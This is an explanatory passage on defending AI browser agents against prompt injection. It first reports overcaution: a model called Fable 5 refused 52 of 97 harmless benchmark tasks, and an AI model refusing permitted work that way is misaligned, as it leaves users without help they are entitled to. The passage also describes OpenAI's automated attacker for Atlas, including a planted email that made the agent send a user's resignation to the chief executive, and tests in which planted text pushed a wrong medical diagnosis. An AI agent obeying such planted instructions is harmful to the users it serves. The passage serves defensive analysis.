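OpenAI trained a model to attack the agent in Atlas, its web browser. This model can try a planted instruction in a simulator, see how the agent reasons about it, and revise the instruction. In one case it wrote an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of writing the out-of-office reply the user had asked for. OpenAI used such attacks to train a more resistant agent. OpenAI has an advantage because outsiders can't see the agent's reasoning, but it still has to find each weakness before they do.

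Chen and colleagues' results are the best argument for improving the model. Training protected it with almost no drop in completed tasks, and a trained model can resist attacks that limits on its permissions would not stop. In one of their tests, planted text contained an instruction to give a plausible but wrong medical diagnosis. Giving a diagnosis was the agent's task, so a check on its tools would have found nothing unusual. The SecPO model gave the right diagnosis despite the planted text, while the Meta-SecAlign model got it wrong.

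Models can also become too cautious. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks that Peters-Gill and colleagues gave it, possibly because it recognised a well-known security benchmark.

The argument for limits outside the model is that nobody can test every wording. A model that resists 800 attempts may fail on the next one, while an agent without access to a table of keys can't reveal them, whatever the attacker writes. Maloyan and Namiot therefore call for changes to the architecture instead of more filters. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) lends this some support. It reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. An attack that reads like a reasonable request is hard for a model to recognise, but limits on the agent's permissions still apply when the model misses it.

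The two approaches can be combined, and Chen and colleagues say their model can run inside any of these systems. A company still has to decide which one to rely on when a mistake would be serious. For stolen keys, payments and software releases, the evidence favours outside limits, since they held even when researchers gave the attacker control of the model. For summaries, reviews and diagnoses, the harm comes from the answer itself, so the choice is between using a more resistant model and having a person check the original document.
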